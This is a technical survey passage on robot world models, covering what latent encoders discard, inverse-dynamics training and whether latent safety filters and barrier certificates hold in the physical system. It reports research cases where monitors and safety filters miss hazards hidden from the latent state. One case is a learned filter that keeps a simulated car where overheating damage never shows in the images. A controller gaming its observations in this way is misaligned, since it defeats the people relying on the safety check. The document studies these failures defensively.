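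| Denoised MDP, split by control only | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Dropped |
| Denoised MDP, split by control and reward | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

The fuller version of the model has three latent parts: $x$ for what is both controllable and relevant to reward, $y$ for what evolves independently of the agent, and $z$ for what affects neither the reward nor the other parts. The model reconstructs the image from all three, but the loss penalizes information in $x$ more heavily, so $x$ tends to contain only what has to be there. The policy depends only on $x$, so information about the bird can remain in $z$, where a monitor might find it, without influencing what the agent does.

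A world model can drop the weather without harm only if the weather changes the reward by the same amount whatever the agent does. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) reports that the method tends to overlook uncontrollable factors even when they might influence the reward.

Jha and colleagues' current model splits the latent state into the same four categories but keeps all of them. It feeds the action to the two controllable groups and predicts reward from the two reward-relevant ones. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is an expert, the average planning score rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on tasks from training and from 0.246 to 0.307 on altered versions of those tasks. In new environments, neither this model nor the one it was based on did meaningfully better than random.

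Information about the vase is not guaranteed to end up in the group for controllable, reward-irrelevant information, because each group is computed from the whole frame. A side-effect penalty on that group, which seems the natural place for one, could therefore miss damage to the vase.

### Predicting the next latent state

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) have no decoder and do not predict rewards. Their main loss is the difference between the predicted latent state $P(z_t,a_t)$ and the encoding of the next image. LeWorldModel is one example, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies the approach to autonomous driving. LeWorldModel also has a loss term that spreads its latent states out in a Gaussian distribution, but neither this term nor the prediction loss specifies which facts the latent state should record.

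Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, report that LeWorldModel's method solved 98% of trials in which a robot pushed one large block. In new scenes with a small pusher and several small objects, it solved 3 of 1,200 trials, and the latent state contained no usable record of where the pusher or the objects were.

They attribute the failure to how little of the image changes when the robot acts. Random actions changed 0.37% of the frame per step, compared with 0.64% in the block task, and the objects hardly moved because the pusher rarely hit them. A model that ignores the objects still predicts the next latent state well. Doubling the objects' size made no difference, but changing the simulator so that more of the frame responded to actions raised success from 0.5% to 53%. A model could likewise ignore a small vase that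 stands still in almost all of the training data and still predict well.

#### When a controller can stabilise a system from the latent state

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that this objective can lose essential information even when training succeeds perfectly. They study a linear system,

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B a_t, \qquad \tilde z_t = F x_t,$$

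where $x_t$ is the physical state and $F$ combines the camera and the encoder, leaving out a constant. A mode is a direction $v$ with $Av = \lambda v$, so with no action, a displacement along $v$ is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step. It dies out if $|\lambda| < 1$. If $|\lambda| > 1$ it grows, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a hand, and the mode is unstable.

Their first lemma assumes that a controller with access to the full state could stabilise the system, and that the observations determine the state. A controller that has only the history of latent states can then stabilise the system if and only if there is no nonzero $v$ with

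$$Av = \lambda v, \qquad |\lambda| \ge 1, \qquad Fv = 0.$$

Every mode that does not decay must remain observable through the encoder. Suppose two starting states differ by a non-decaying mode $v$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, that the encoder maps to zero. Both states have the same latent state, so the controller takes the same action in both, and their latent states stay equal at every later step. After $t$ steps the physical states still differ by $\lambda^t v$, which does not shrink, so the controller cannot bring both to rest. If no such $v$ exists, a controller can estimate the full state from the latent history, with an error that decays to zero, and act on the estimate.

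The second lemma says that there are systems and data for which next-latent training reaches its minimum while discarding every unstable mode. Their two-variable example shows how:

$$p_{t+1} = 1.25\,p_t + a_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = 0.85\,q_t + 0.6\,a_t.$$

Here $p$ is unstable and $q$ decays. If the encoder keeps only $q$, the predictor $0.85\,q_t + 0.6\,a_t$ is exactly right at every step, so the prediction loss is zero. If $q$ also has a Gaussian distribution in the data, rescaling it minimizes the spreading term, and the total loss cannot go any lower. Yet the controller cannot distinguish two runs that start with the same $q$ but with $p = 0$ in one and $p = 0.01$ in the other. Their values of $p$ differ by 0.87 after 20 steps and by about 75 after 40.

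An encoder that kept only $p$ could do equally well on this loss, so the lemma does not establish which encoder training will find. In the experiment, Toso and colleagues hid the two variables in observations of six numbers, limited the latent state to one number, and started the system with far more variation in $q$ than in $p$. They chose this starting variation to resemble data from a cautious operator, who rarely lets an unstable system stray far. The trained model learned the wrong direction, and the controller built on it failed.

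### Recovering the actions

Both studies remedy this by training another network, called an inverse dynamics model, to infer the agent's actions from the latent states before and after them. This network is needed only during training, but its errors also update the encoder, which therefore has to keep enough information to infer the actions.

Strohm and colleagues raised success from 0.3% to 35% by adding inverse dynamics. The model solved 99% of the trials that required only moving the pusher, 16% of the hard pushing trials and none of the hardest. When they shuffled the training actions so that they no longer matched the images, success stayed at 0.3%. The benefit therefore came from the link between actions and images.

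The number of steps between the two latent states matters. In the two-variable example, an encoder that keeps only $q$ recovers every single action exactly, since $a_t = (q_{t+1} - 0.85\,q_t)/0.6$. It still drops the unstable variable. Over two steps,

$$p_2 = 1.5625\,p_0 + 1.25\,a_0 + a_1, \qquad q_2 = 0.7225\,q_0 + 0.51\,a_0 + 0.6\,a_1.$$

The encoder must keep both variables to recover the actions exactly over two steps, because $q$ alone gives only one equation for the two unknown actions. Both variables together give two equations with a unique solution.

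Toso and colleagues prove this in general. The reachable directions within $H$ steps are all the displacements that some sequence of $H$ actions can add to the state, which are the combinations of the columns of

$$\mathcal{C}_H = \begin{bmatrix} A^{H-1}B & \cdots & AB & B\end{bmatrix}.$$

If the training actions vary freely enough and a linear network recovers all $H$ actions exactly from the first and last latent states, then $Fv \neq 0$ for every nonzero reachable $v$. To see why, note that for a fixed starting state, the actions, stacked into one vector $\mathbf{a}$, affect the last latent state only through $F\mathcal{C}_H\mathbf{a}$. Because the network recovers every $\mathbf{a}$, no two action sequences can produce the same last latent state, so $F\mathcal{C}_H q = 0$ only for $q = 0$. Any reachable $v$ has the form $\mathcal{C}_H q$, so $Fv = 0$ implies $v = 0$.

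The theorem protects directions rather than individual variables. In the example, the only direction reachable in one step is $(1, 0.6)$. This direction has a nonzero $q$ component, so an encoder that keeps only $q$ satisfies the theorem even though it loses $p$.

Exact recovery also requires $mH \le \min\{d,n\}$, where $m$ is the number of action variables, $H$ the horizon, $d$ the size of the latent state and $n$ the number of physical variables. Over longer horizons exact recovery is usually impossible, so the loss can only bring the model closer to it. A second theorem explains why the loss favours unstable modes. Under some further conditions, the directions in which actions have the largest accumulated effect converge to the unstable ones as $H$ grows. In the example, after ten steps the first action's effect has grown from 1 to 7.5 in $p$ and shrunk from 0.6 to 0.14 in $q$. Even with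 a one-dimensional latent state, training with action recovery found the unstable direction, and the resulting controller worked.

#### CartPole, Walker2D and PointMaze

Toso and colleagues then ran tests on three simulated nonlinear tasks with latent states of 192 numbers. In CartPole, the controller must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. They compared a linear feedback rule, computed from the model's behaviour near the upright position, with two planners that search over action sequences. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

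| Training | Linear feedback | Cross-entropy planner | Gradient planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction and spreading term | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Multi-step prediction and spreading term | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One-step prediction and action recovery | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The linear rule fails completely without action recovery, as the theory suggests. But the planners succeed with the same models, so those latent states must still contain usable information about the pole. The models trained with the spreading term evidently had inaccurate dynamics near the balance point, which frequent replanning can correct for.

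Walker2D is a two-legged robot that falls without constant correction. Planning with the true simulator moved it 14.43 metres on average, compared with 9.15 metres for the model with action recovery and 0.06 and 0.66 metres for the two models with the spreading term. PointMaze, where a point moves through a maze, has no unstable modes. The model with multi-step prediction and the spreading term reached the maze's goal in 90% of trials with the cross-entropy planner, and the models with action recovery reached it in 90% to 100%.

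These encoders also received direct measurements of the robot's body, which for CartPole are the full physical state. When Toso and colleagues removed these measurements from CartPole models built on iBOT, a pre-trained image encoder, success fell to zero with every controller. The experiments therefore do not show that action recovery can extract unstable modes from images alone. Action recovery cannot restore information that a fixed pre-trained encoder has lost.

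### Side effects and fixed hazards

Any change the agent can cause within $H$ steps lies in a reachable direction. In a linear system with exact recovery, the encoder therefore cannot map such a side effect to zero, even if the reward ignores it. None of the reward-based objectives guarantees that these side effects are kept.

A similar argument applies to the delivery robot, although it is not linear. Recovering single moves gives no reason to record the vase, because consecutive positions already reveal each move. But if the robot starts with the vase intact and is back at the start two moves later, it may have stayed put, gone into the hall and back, or gone onto the detour and back. These cases can't be distinguished from positions alone, but a broken vase shows that the robot went into the hall. Recovering actions over two moves therefore favours recording the vase, provided that the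 training data include trips that break it, which data from a careful robot would not.

Objects that the agent moves only indirectly are also harder to retain. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained encoders with one-step action recovery in place of the spreading term. In a block-pushing task, a linear readout of the latent state explained 99% of the variation in the pusher's position but only 66% of that in the block's orientation. With the spreading term, it explained 93% of the variation in orientation.

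Nothing in the theorem protects a hazard that the agent cannot move, such as a hole in the floor. The first lemma does not cover it either, because a fixed hole is a quantity that never decays and that no action can correct, which the lemma's assumptions rule out. (In one robot experiment, an encoder trained with inverse dynamics did drop a static block.)

The owner's request to wait has the same problem. Ivashkov and colleagues trained an encoder on images of two dots, one that the actions moved and one that moved at random. The encoder ignored the random dot, since recording it would have made the next latent state harder to predict without helping to recover the actions. They acknowledge that their method may discard information a later task needs, and "consider this a feature rather than a bug".

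*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) deliberately keeps some information from the planner. It splits the latent state into controllable and uncontrollable parts, trains the uncontrollable part not to reveal the actions, and plans with only the controllable part. When two irrelevant coloured rectangles were added to the images, it succeeded at block pushing 87% of the time, compared with 1% for LeWorldModel's method. The design assumes that uncontrollable things never influence controllable ones. An owner's request does not physically affect the robot, so it fits this assumption, and a correctly trained model would put it in the part that the planner ignores.

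## When a safety guarantee on the compressed state holds in the world

A designer who does not trust a planner to avoid harm can add a safety filter. On a robot that works from camera images, the filter usually reads the latent state instead of the images. A designer can sometimes prove that such a filter keeps the latent state in a safe region forever, but whether the robot itself stays safe depends on what the encoder left out of the latent state.

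### Safety filters and barriers

To build the latent safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, people label images as failures or non-failures. A classifier then learns a margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative for latent states that look like failures. From this margin, the filter learns a safety value, the lowest margin that the robot will meet from a latent state onwards if it acts as safely as it can:

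$$V_{\text{safe}}(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V_{\text{safe}}(P(z,a))\right\},$$

where $P$ predicts the next latent state. The safety value can be negative before anything has visibly gone wrong. If a robot yanks an open bag of sweets up by its bottom, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, even though the camera does not show a spill yet. The fallback action is the one with the highest safety value.

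The safety filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) predicts the latent state that the proposed action leads to. If that state's safety value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback.

Switching like this can get in the way of the task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show a switching filter that prevents a robot from spilling the bag but also stops it from lifting the bag at all. They use a gentler filter based on a barrier function.

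A barrier function $h$ is at least zero in the safe region and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require the agent's actions to satisfy a condition that, in its simplest form, is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

for some rate $\alpha > 0$. Suppose $h$ is a robot's distance from a wall in metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The robot may then approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at half a metre per second from half a metre away. Under this condition $h$ stays above $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. If a disturbance pushes $h$ below zero anyway, the condition forces it to rise again. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition, so it corrects the planner gradually.

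A safety value learned from a classifier makes a poor barrier. The classifier's output is nearly flat on both sides of the boundary and jumps at the boundary itself, so all actions look about equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues prove that under mild conditions, a smoother margin guarantees a smoother safety value, and they penalise steep slopes when training the classifier. They also train the safety value on actions the task policy would take, not just on cautious ones. On a real robot arm, 80% of trials completed the task safely with their method, compared with 38% with switching.

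Both kinds of filter assume that the observation shows whether a failure has occurred, and both judge actions by predicted latent states. According to the paper on the original filter, the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

### Carrying a latent guarantee back to the physical system

Designing a barrier becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows, so there is good reason to design it in a small latent space. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out when the resulting safety guarantee also holds for the full system.

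Let $E$ be the encoder, applied here to the ground state $x$, and let $\phi$ be a barrier function on latent states. The model error $\gamma$ is the largest gap, over all ground states in the region of interest, between how fast the latent state really changes and how fast the latent model predicts it will change. If $L$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$, this error can make $\phi$ fall faster than predicted by at most $L\gamma$:

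$$\frac{d}{dt}\phi(E(x)) \ge -\alpha\,\phi(E(x)) - L\gamma.$$

When $\phi$ falls to $-L\gamma/\alpha$, the right-hand side is zero and $\phi$ cannot fall further, so a system that starts above this level stays above it.

This implies safety only if every ground state in the certified set is safe. Lutkus and colleagues count a latent state as safe only if the encoder maps no unsafe ground state to it, and they require every latent state with $\phi(z) \ge -L\gamma/\alpha$ to be safe in this sense.

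The paper's example has two cars on a plane that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state has six numbers, a position and a heading for each car. The encoder keeps three: two for the cars' relative position and one for the heading of the car the controller steers. An unmodelled disturbance of size up to 1 gives $\gamma = 1$. With $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$, the margin is 0.5, so the controller enforces a distance of 5. In simulation, the steered car reached its target without getting too close to the other car, even though the disturbance always pushed them together.

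The encoder drops half the numbers but keeps everything that determines the distance, so no cell mixes safe and unsafe states. The delivery robot's map, however, keeps only position, so if "unsafe" means that the vase is broken, each of the six cells contains an unsafe ground state. No latent state then counts as safe, so the theorem provides no safety guarantee.

Even where the encoder keeps the right information, the model error can be too large for the guarantee to hold. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to a simulated drone that had to carry a hanging load through a gate. Their encoder compressed 16 numbers to 8. The worst model error was 2.46. Allowing for it made the margins for all three safety constraints negative, so the formal guarantee did not apply to the trained model. They attribute the error mainly to extreme swings of the load, which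 the linear latent model could not capture.

Their method still helped in practice. When they computed each constraint's worst case over all the states consistent with sensor noise, the drone got through the gate in all five trials, compared with only one of five when they used a single estimated state. Better sensors would shrink this set of possible states but not a cell, which depends on the encoder.

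*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) instead restricts which encoders the designer may use and lets each latent state lead to several possible next states. This gives sound guarantees, but it does not help with an encoder that is already trained.

### A failure with no model error

How badly can a guarantee fail if the latent model is perfect but the encoder drops something relevant to safety? Mootz and colleagues answer this in *Latent Safety Filters* with a system of two variables,

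$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2 + u, \qquad \dot x_2 = -a\,x_2 + b\,x_1,$$

where a dot means the rate of change and $u$ is the action. The encoder keeps only $x_1$, so each cell contains every possible value of $x_2$.

Let $c = 0$, so that $x_2$ has no effect on $x_1$, and let $a = -1$, so that $x_2$ grows on its own. True safety is measured by $h = 1 - x_1 - x_2$. The system starts at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 0.01$, and the controller, which sees only the latent state, takes no action. Then $x_1$ stays at 0 while $x_2$ grows as $0.01\,e^t$.

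| Time | Latent state | Latent barrier $1 - z$ | Hidden $x_2$ | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1.48 | −0.48 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 220 | −219 |

The system becomes unsafe when $0.01\,e^t = 1$, after about 4.6 time units. The latent model $\dot z = u$ has zero error throughout, and $1 - z$ satisfies the barrier condition for every rate $\alpha$.

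This is consistent with the theorem that Lutkus and colleagues prove, because the theorem's requirement on the certified set is not met here. For any $x_1$, a large enough $x_2$ makes the state unsafe, so every cell contains an unsafe state. But the robot cannot detect this failure from anything it can measure at run time.

A second run that starts at $x_2 = 0$ shows why. In that run, $x_2$ stays at 0 and true safety stays at 1 forever. Both runs have the same latent states and actions at every moment, so a monitor that computes its output from these histories must raise an alarm in both runs or in neither. Trying other actions would not help, because with $c = 0$ no action can make $x_2$ affect $x_1$.

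Several recent filters become more cautious when the world model seems unreliable. Seo and colleagues train several predictors and treat a transition as unsafe if their predictions disagree too much. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found that such predictors can agree and still be wrong. In their simulation, a car moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area as it had in training, and the disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. When the two diverge, the filter considers a wider range of possible latent states and acts on the worst of them, which kept the car from crashing in the same simulation.

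In the two-variable system, that comparison gives an error of exactly zero at every step, so their filter would not become more cautious.

### Three conditions that rule out a certificate

The barrier $1 - z$ was a bad choice, since it overstates true safety whenever $x_2$ is positive. Mootz and colleagues show that no other choice would work. They define a certificate as a function $\phi$ of the latent state that never exceeds true safety in any ground state the system can reach:

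$$\phi(E(x)) \le h(x).$$

If such a function is at least zero, the system is safe. In the example, $\phi(0)$ would have to be lower than every value that true safety takes in the unsafe run. Those values fall without limit, so no number is low enough.

The outcome in the example depends on each of three conditions: the latent state never reveals the dropped variable, the variable is unstable, and true safety has no lower limit across the reachable states of a cell.

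If $c$ is not zero, $x_2$ affects how $x_1$ moves, and a monitor can recover $x_2$ as $(\dot x_1 - u)/c$. This estimate may be inaccurate when $c$ is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise. With $c = 0.01$, an error of 0.001 in the measured $\dot x_1$ becomes an error of 0.1 in $x_2$.

If $a$ is positive, $x_2$ no longer grows by itself. It stays bounded as long as $x_1$ does, so true safety can fall only by a bounded amount.

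To show that the third condition matters too, Mootz and colleagues keep $x_2$ hidden and unstable but limit the damage it can do. They replace $x_2$ in the safety function with $\tanh(x_2)$, which levels off at 1:

$$h = 1 - x_1 - \tanh(x_2).$$

True safety is now always greater than $-x_1$, so $\phi(z) = -z$ is a certificate, and keeping $x_1$ at or below 0 keeps the system safe. The run that failed after 4.6 time units now stays safe forever, although its safety value approaches zero. The certificate is conservative because it must hold for the worst-case $x_2$. It excludes every $x_1$ above 0, even though any $x_1$ up to 1 would be safe when $x_2$ is 0.

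Toso and colleagues proved that next-latent training can reach its lowest possible loss even when the encoder drops unstable modes, so an encoder can have such a blind spot without any mistake in training.

### The transfer bound

When safety within a cell can fall only so far, a latent barrier does say something about the physical system. Mootz and colleagues pick a reference state $x_z$ in each cell and measure how much less safe any other reachable state in that cell can be:

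$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\left[h(x_z) - h(x)\right],$$

where $x$ ranges over the reachable states in the cell and "sup" is the maximum, or the limit if there is no exact maximum. They call this the fiber defect. Let $\bar D$ be the largest defect of any reachable cell. If the barrier condition holds on the latent model and $\phi(z) \le h(x_z)$ in every reachable cell, a system that starts with $\phi \ge -L\gamma/\alpha$ satisfies

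$$h(x(t)) \ \ge\ \phi(z(t)) - D(z(t)) \ \ge\ -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + \bar D\right)$$

at all later times.

The argument about model error shows that $\phi$ never falls below $-L\gamma/\alpha$. The designer has to enforce the requirement $\phi(z) \le h(x_z)$, which makes the reference state of the current cell at least as safe as $\phi$ indicates. The actual state is less safe than the reference state by at most $D$.

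The numerical example uses the stable version of the two-variable system, with $b = 1$, no action and safety defined as $1 - x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$. The latent state stays at 0.5, so the barrier $1 - z$ is always 0.5. $x_2$ starts between −0.5 and 0.8 and, for $a = 0.8$, never exceeds 0.8. The defect relative to a reference state with $x_2 = 0$ is therefore $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. True safety is at least $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, and it equals 0.1 when $x_2$ starts at 0.8.

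A finite defect doesn't guarantee safety, though. $x_2$ settles at $0.5/a$, which is higher for smaller $a$. At $a = 0.5$, true safety falls towards zero, and at $a = 0.4$ it ends up at −0.125, while the latent barrier is still 0.5.

The defect is also not always easy to compute. Mootz and colleagues give a simpler bound for systems in which differences between the hidden parts of two states shrink at a steady rate. This bound depends only on the initial size of the hidden part, the strength of the influences on it, the rate at which differences shrink, and how sharply safety varies within a cell. At $a = 0.8$ it gives about 1.43, more than three times the actual defect of 0.4, so a designer who relied on it could not certify a system that is in fact safe.

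The general bound is negative, so on its own it only limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee safety, the filter has to enforce a stricter barrier, $\phi - (L\gamma/\alpha + \bar D)$, just as the two-car controller enforces a distance of 5 to guarantee 4.5. The designer must then recheck the barrier condition, because there may be no action that keeps the system inside the smaller region.

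Suppose the delivery robot's safety value is 0.5 while the vase is intact and −0.5 once it is broken. If the robot sometimes goes through the hall, it can later be in any of the six cells with the vase broken. A correct certificate then can't exceed −0.5 in any cell, which makes it useless. If the vase starts intact and a filter keeps the robot out of the hall, the robot can never reach a state with a broken vase, and the certificate can be 0.5 in every cell it visits. The guarantee therefore depends on the robot's behaviour as well as on the encoder, and the robot has to give up its short route to get the better one.

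### Detectability

Control theorists call a system detectable if every part of its state that the measurements never reveal decays to zero on its own. In the previous section, a controller needed this property to stabilise a system from its latent states. A safety certificate requires less, because a hidden variable can grow without bound if safety does not depend on it.

Mootz and colleagues make this exact for linear systems,

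$$\dot x = Ax + Bu, \qquad z = Cx, \qquad h(x) = w^\top x + \text{constant}.$$

A direction $v$ is hidden if $CA^k v = 0$ for $k = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, so a displacement along $v$ never affects the latent state. Any controller that uses only the latent state therefore takes the same actions from two ground states that differ by a hidden displacement $d$, and so $\dot d = Ad$, as in the earlier argument about stabilising controllers.

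Safety is detectable through the encoder if $w^\top v = 0$ for every hidden direction $v$ along which displacements grow. In the impossibility example, $x_2$ is hidden and grows, and $h = 1 - x_1 - x_2$ depends on it, so the condition fails. With $h = 1 - x_1$ the condition holds, even though $x_2$ still grows without limit. A designer who knows $A$, $C$ and $w$ can check this condition before training a controller or a barrier.

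If safety is detectable in this sense, the defect is finite, and any barrier that meets the conditions of the transfer bound carries over with a finite margin. If it is not, no continuous function of the latent state is a certificate. To prove this, Mootz and colleagues take one run $x(t)$ and add and subtract a small hidden displacement that grows, which gives two more runs with the same latent states. A certificate cannot exceed the safety of the least safe run, so

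$$\phi(z(t)) \le h(x(t)) - \varepsilon\left|w^\top e^{At}d\right|.$$

The last term grows without limit, but a continuous function on a bounded set of latent states cannot decrease without limit. The proof also covers controllers that remember earlier latent states, because their memories are identical in all three runs.

The result assumes that the visible part of the state and the set of starting states are bounded. The impossibility half also requires a run in which safety does not increase without limit, and the system must be able to start anywhere close to that run's starting point. Without such a run, there are exceptions. In the two-variable system with $b = 1$ and $a = -1$, a controller that holds $x_1$ at −1 drives $x_2$ towards minus infinity from any start below 1, so the system keeps getting safer even though $x_2$ is hidden and unstable.

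The theorem also excludes hidden quantities that neither grow nor shrink by themselves, because their growth rate alone does not determine whether the guarantee holds in the world. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, $x_2$ stays constant if $x_1$ is 0. If $x_1$ is 0.5, $x_2$ increases steadily, and a system that starts at $x_2 = 0$ with safety $1 - x_1 - x_2$ becomes unsafe after one time unit. Many ordinary hazards, such as a hole in the floor, are of this kind. For these, the designer has to work out directly how unsafe the reachable states in each cell can be.

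### Measurements on CartPole

Mootz and colleagues also show the impossibility in CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The track extends 2 metres to either side of the centre, and safety is $1 - |p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position.

Suppose the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast it is changing. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on these two numbers and the push on the cart, so the latent model can be exact. Mootz and colleagues ran the same controller twice, with the pole starting at the same slight tilt. The cart started at rest in the centre in the first run, and 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at half a metre per second, in the second. The latent histories were identical, but the cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in the first run and off the other end after 1.8 seconds in the second.

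They then trained encoders that compress all four physical variables to two numbers, 30 in the ordinary way and 30 with an extra loss that rewards keeping the cart's position readable from the latent state. Both kinds imitated an expert controller equally well. The cart left the track with one ordinary encoder, and they excluded that encoder from the comparison of guarantees.

| Measurement | Ordinary encoders | With the extra loss |
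|---|---|---|
| Error in reading the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average margin for model error | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with any region left to certify | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Comparing the encoders by model error would tend to favor the ordinary ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Comparing them by the defect reverses the ranking, with no overlap between the two groups. For a typical ordinary encoder, the two margins add up to about 1, the highest safety the cart can have, so nothing can be certified. With the extra loss, the sum is about 0.38.

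The number of encoders with a region left to certify also depends on the rate $\alpha$, which was 4 in these tests. A higher rate shrinks the margin for model error, $L\gamma/\alpha$. With the extra loss, the number rose from 3 of 30 at $\alpha = 1$ to all 30 at $\alpha = 8$, while for the ordinary encoders it was zero at every rate tested. But a higher rate also lets the system approach the boundary faster, which *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes as less restrictive but more myopic.

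These numbers measure whether the theory could have guaranteed the cart's safety in advance, not how often it was safe. Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept the cart on the track. In the one failure, the latent barrier's value was still 0.26 when the cart reached the end of the track. Mootz and colleagues estimated the defect from sampled states, which they say is good enough for diagnosing an encoder but not for certifying it.

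### What the theory assumes

The CartPole encoders took the true physical state as input, and their training also used exact rates of change and an expert with access to the full state. World models that learn from images have none of these. The theory also assumes that the latent state is a smooth function of the current ground state, whereas many world models compute it from a history of observations. It is an open question whether the results extend to those models.

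The impossibility result requires the dropped variable to be perfectly hidden. A learned encoder will often keep a little information about the variable, and a monitor with memory might then recover it. Mootz and colleagues leave open how long recovery would take and how much noise the monitor could tolerate.

Safety-relevant information can be missing from camera observations before the encoder compresses them. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes estimation gaps, where the observations do not show that something is already wrong (an overheating pan looks normal), from prediction gaps, where a failure is visible once it happens but the robot could not have predicted it.

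A filter can also cause harm when it has access to the full state. Choi and colleagues show that a barrier filter with this access can keep its safety function above zero while driving other variables towards infinity, which would not have happened without the filter. Because a barrier protects only what its safety function measures, all the guarantees here, including the transfer bound, leave out any harm that the designer did not write into $h$.

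Computing either margin requires the true state, but a robot's logs usually contain only observations, actions and outcomes. Mootz and colleagues therefore later proposed a substitute for the defect that they can count from recorded transitions labelled safe or unsafe.

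## Robot experiments on hazards missing from the latent state

Someone has to measure a hazard to label a robot's transitions as safe or unsafe, even if the robot cannot measure it. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy did this for two kitchen tasks in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, first posted in October 2025. For each task, they trained one world model on colour images and another that also had a sensor suited to the hazard. They used an infrared camera for overheating wax and a touch sensor for rice in an opaque bottle. They then compared the safety filters built on the two models.

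Earlier evidence on compression was less direct. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which predictable but irrelevant background detail made a model perform worse on its task. Those experiments did not show which features of a latent state encode a physical hazard.

### Wax on a hot plate

In the first task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated. Colour images can show that wax has melted, but by then it may already be too hot. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap.

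They ran each filter 20 times while the robot's default policy held the pan in place. The filter with infrared lifted the pan every time. The filter with only colour images lifted it in 3 trials and left it on the hot plate in the other 17, or 85%. Each trial ended when the filter lifted the pan safely or when the filter's own classifier reported a failure, so the 85% measures how often the filter failed to lift the pan, not how often the pan overheated.

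The colour-only filter intervened at a lower temperature on average than the filter with infrared, but its fallback action usually left the pan where it was. Errors in its world model's predictions may explain this. When Kim and colleagues had both models predict 16 steps ahead, the colour-only model wrongly predicted failure for 17% of safe action sequences, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one case, it misjudged whether lifting the pan would cause a failure.

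In a simulated version of the task, a car starts out cool and stationary on a hot patch of ground and has to leave before it overheats. In the colour images, an overheated car looks burnt only after it has left the patch. The filter trained on these images learned to keep the car on the patch, where the damage never shows. A filter trained on both colour and infrared images learned to accelerate the car off the patch.

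Safety labels could not fix this because the colour images contained too little of the information needed to recognise failures. Kim and colleagues let the failure classifier's errors adjust the whole world model, so training did push the encoder to keep any such information.

### How much an observation reveals about safety

Kim and colleagues measure an estimation gap with mutual information. Let $Y$ be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and $X$ the observation. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the observation, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ is the difference between them. Dividing by its maximum gives

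$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = 1 - \frac{H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

which is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about safety and 1 if it settles the question. Exact values are hard to compute for images, but any classifier gives a lower bound, because its average log loss (the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the true label) cannot be less than $H(Y \mid X)$.

For the wax task, the estimate was 0.221 with colour images and 0.801 with infrared. Plain accuracy differed much less, at 87.0% and 96.9%. Most of the data were safe, so a classifier could have high accuracy while missing most of the unsafe cases. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases, was 62.6% with colour images and 98.3% with infrared.

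About 10% of the outcomes in the 16-step predictions were unsafe. If the same share applies here, a classifier that labelled every case "safe" would have zero mutual information but would still be about 90% accurate, which is higher than the colour-only classifier's accuracy. The two accuracy figures would also imply that the colour-only classifier correctly identified about 93% of safe cases but only 32% of unsafe ones.

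The measure needs labels, so it cannot detect a hazard that nobody has thought to label. Mootz and colleagues add in *Latent Safety Filters* that it ignores how the missing quantity changes over time, so a hidden quantity that dies out could get the same score as one that keeps growing.

### An extra sensor during training

A robot may not need an infrared camera after training. Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. Using the filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

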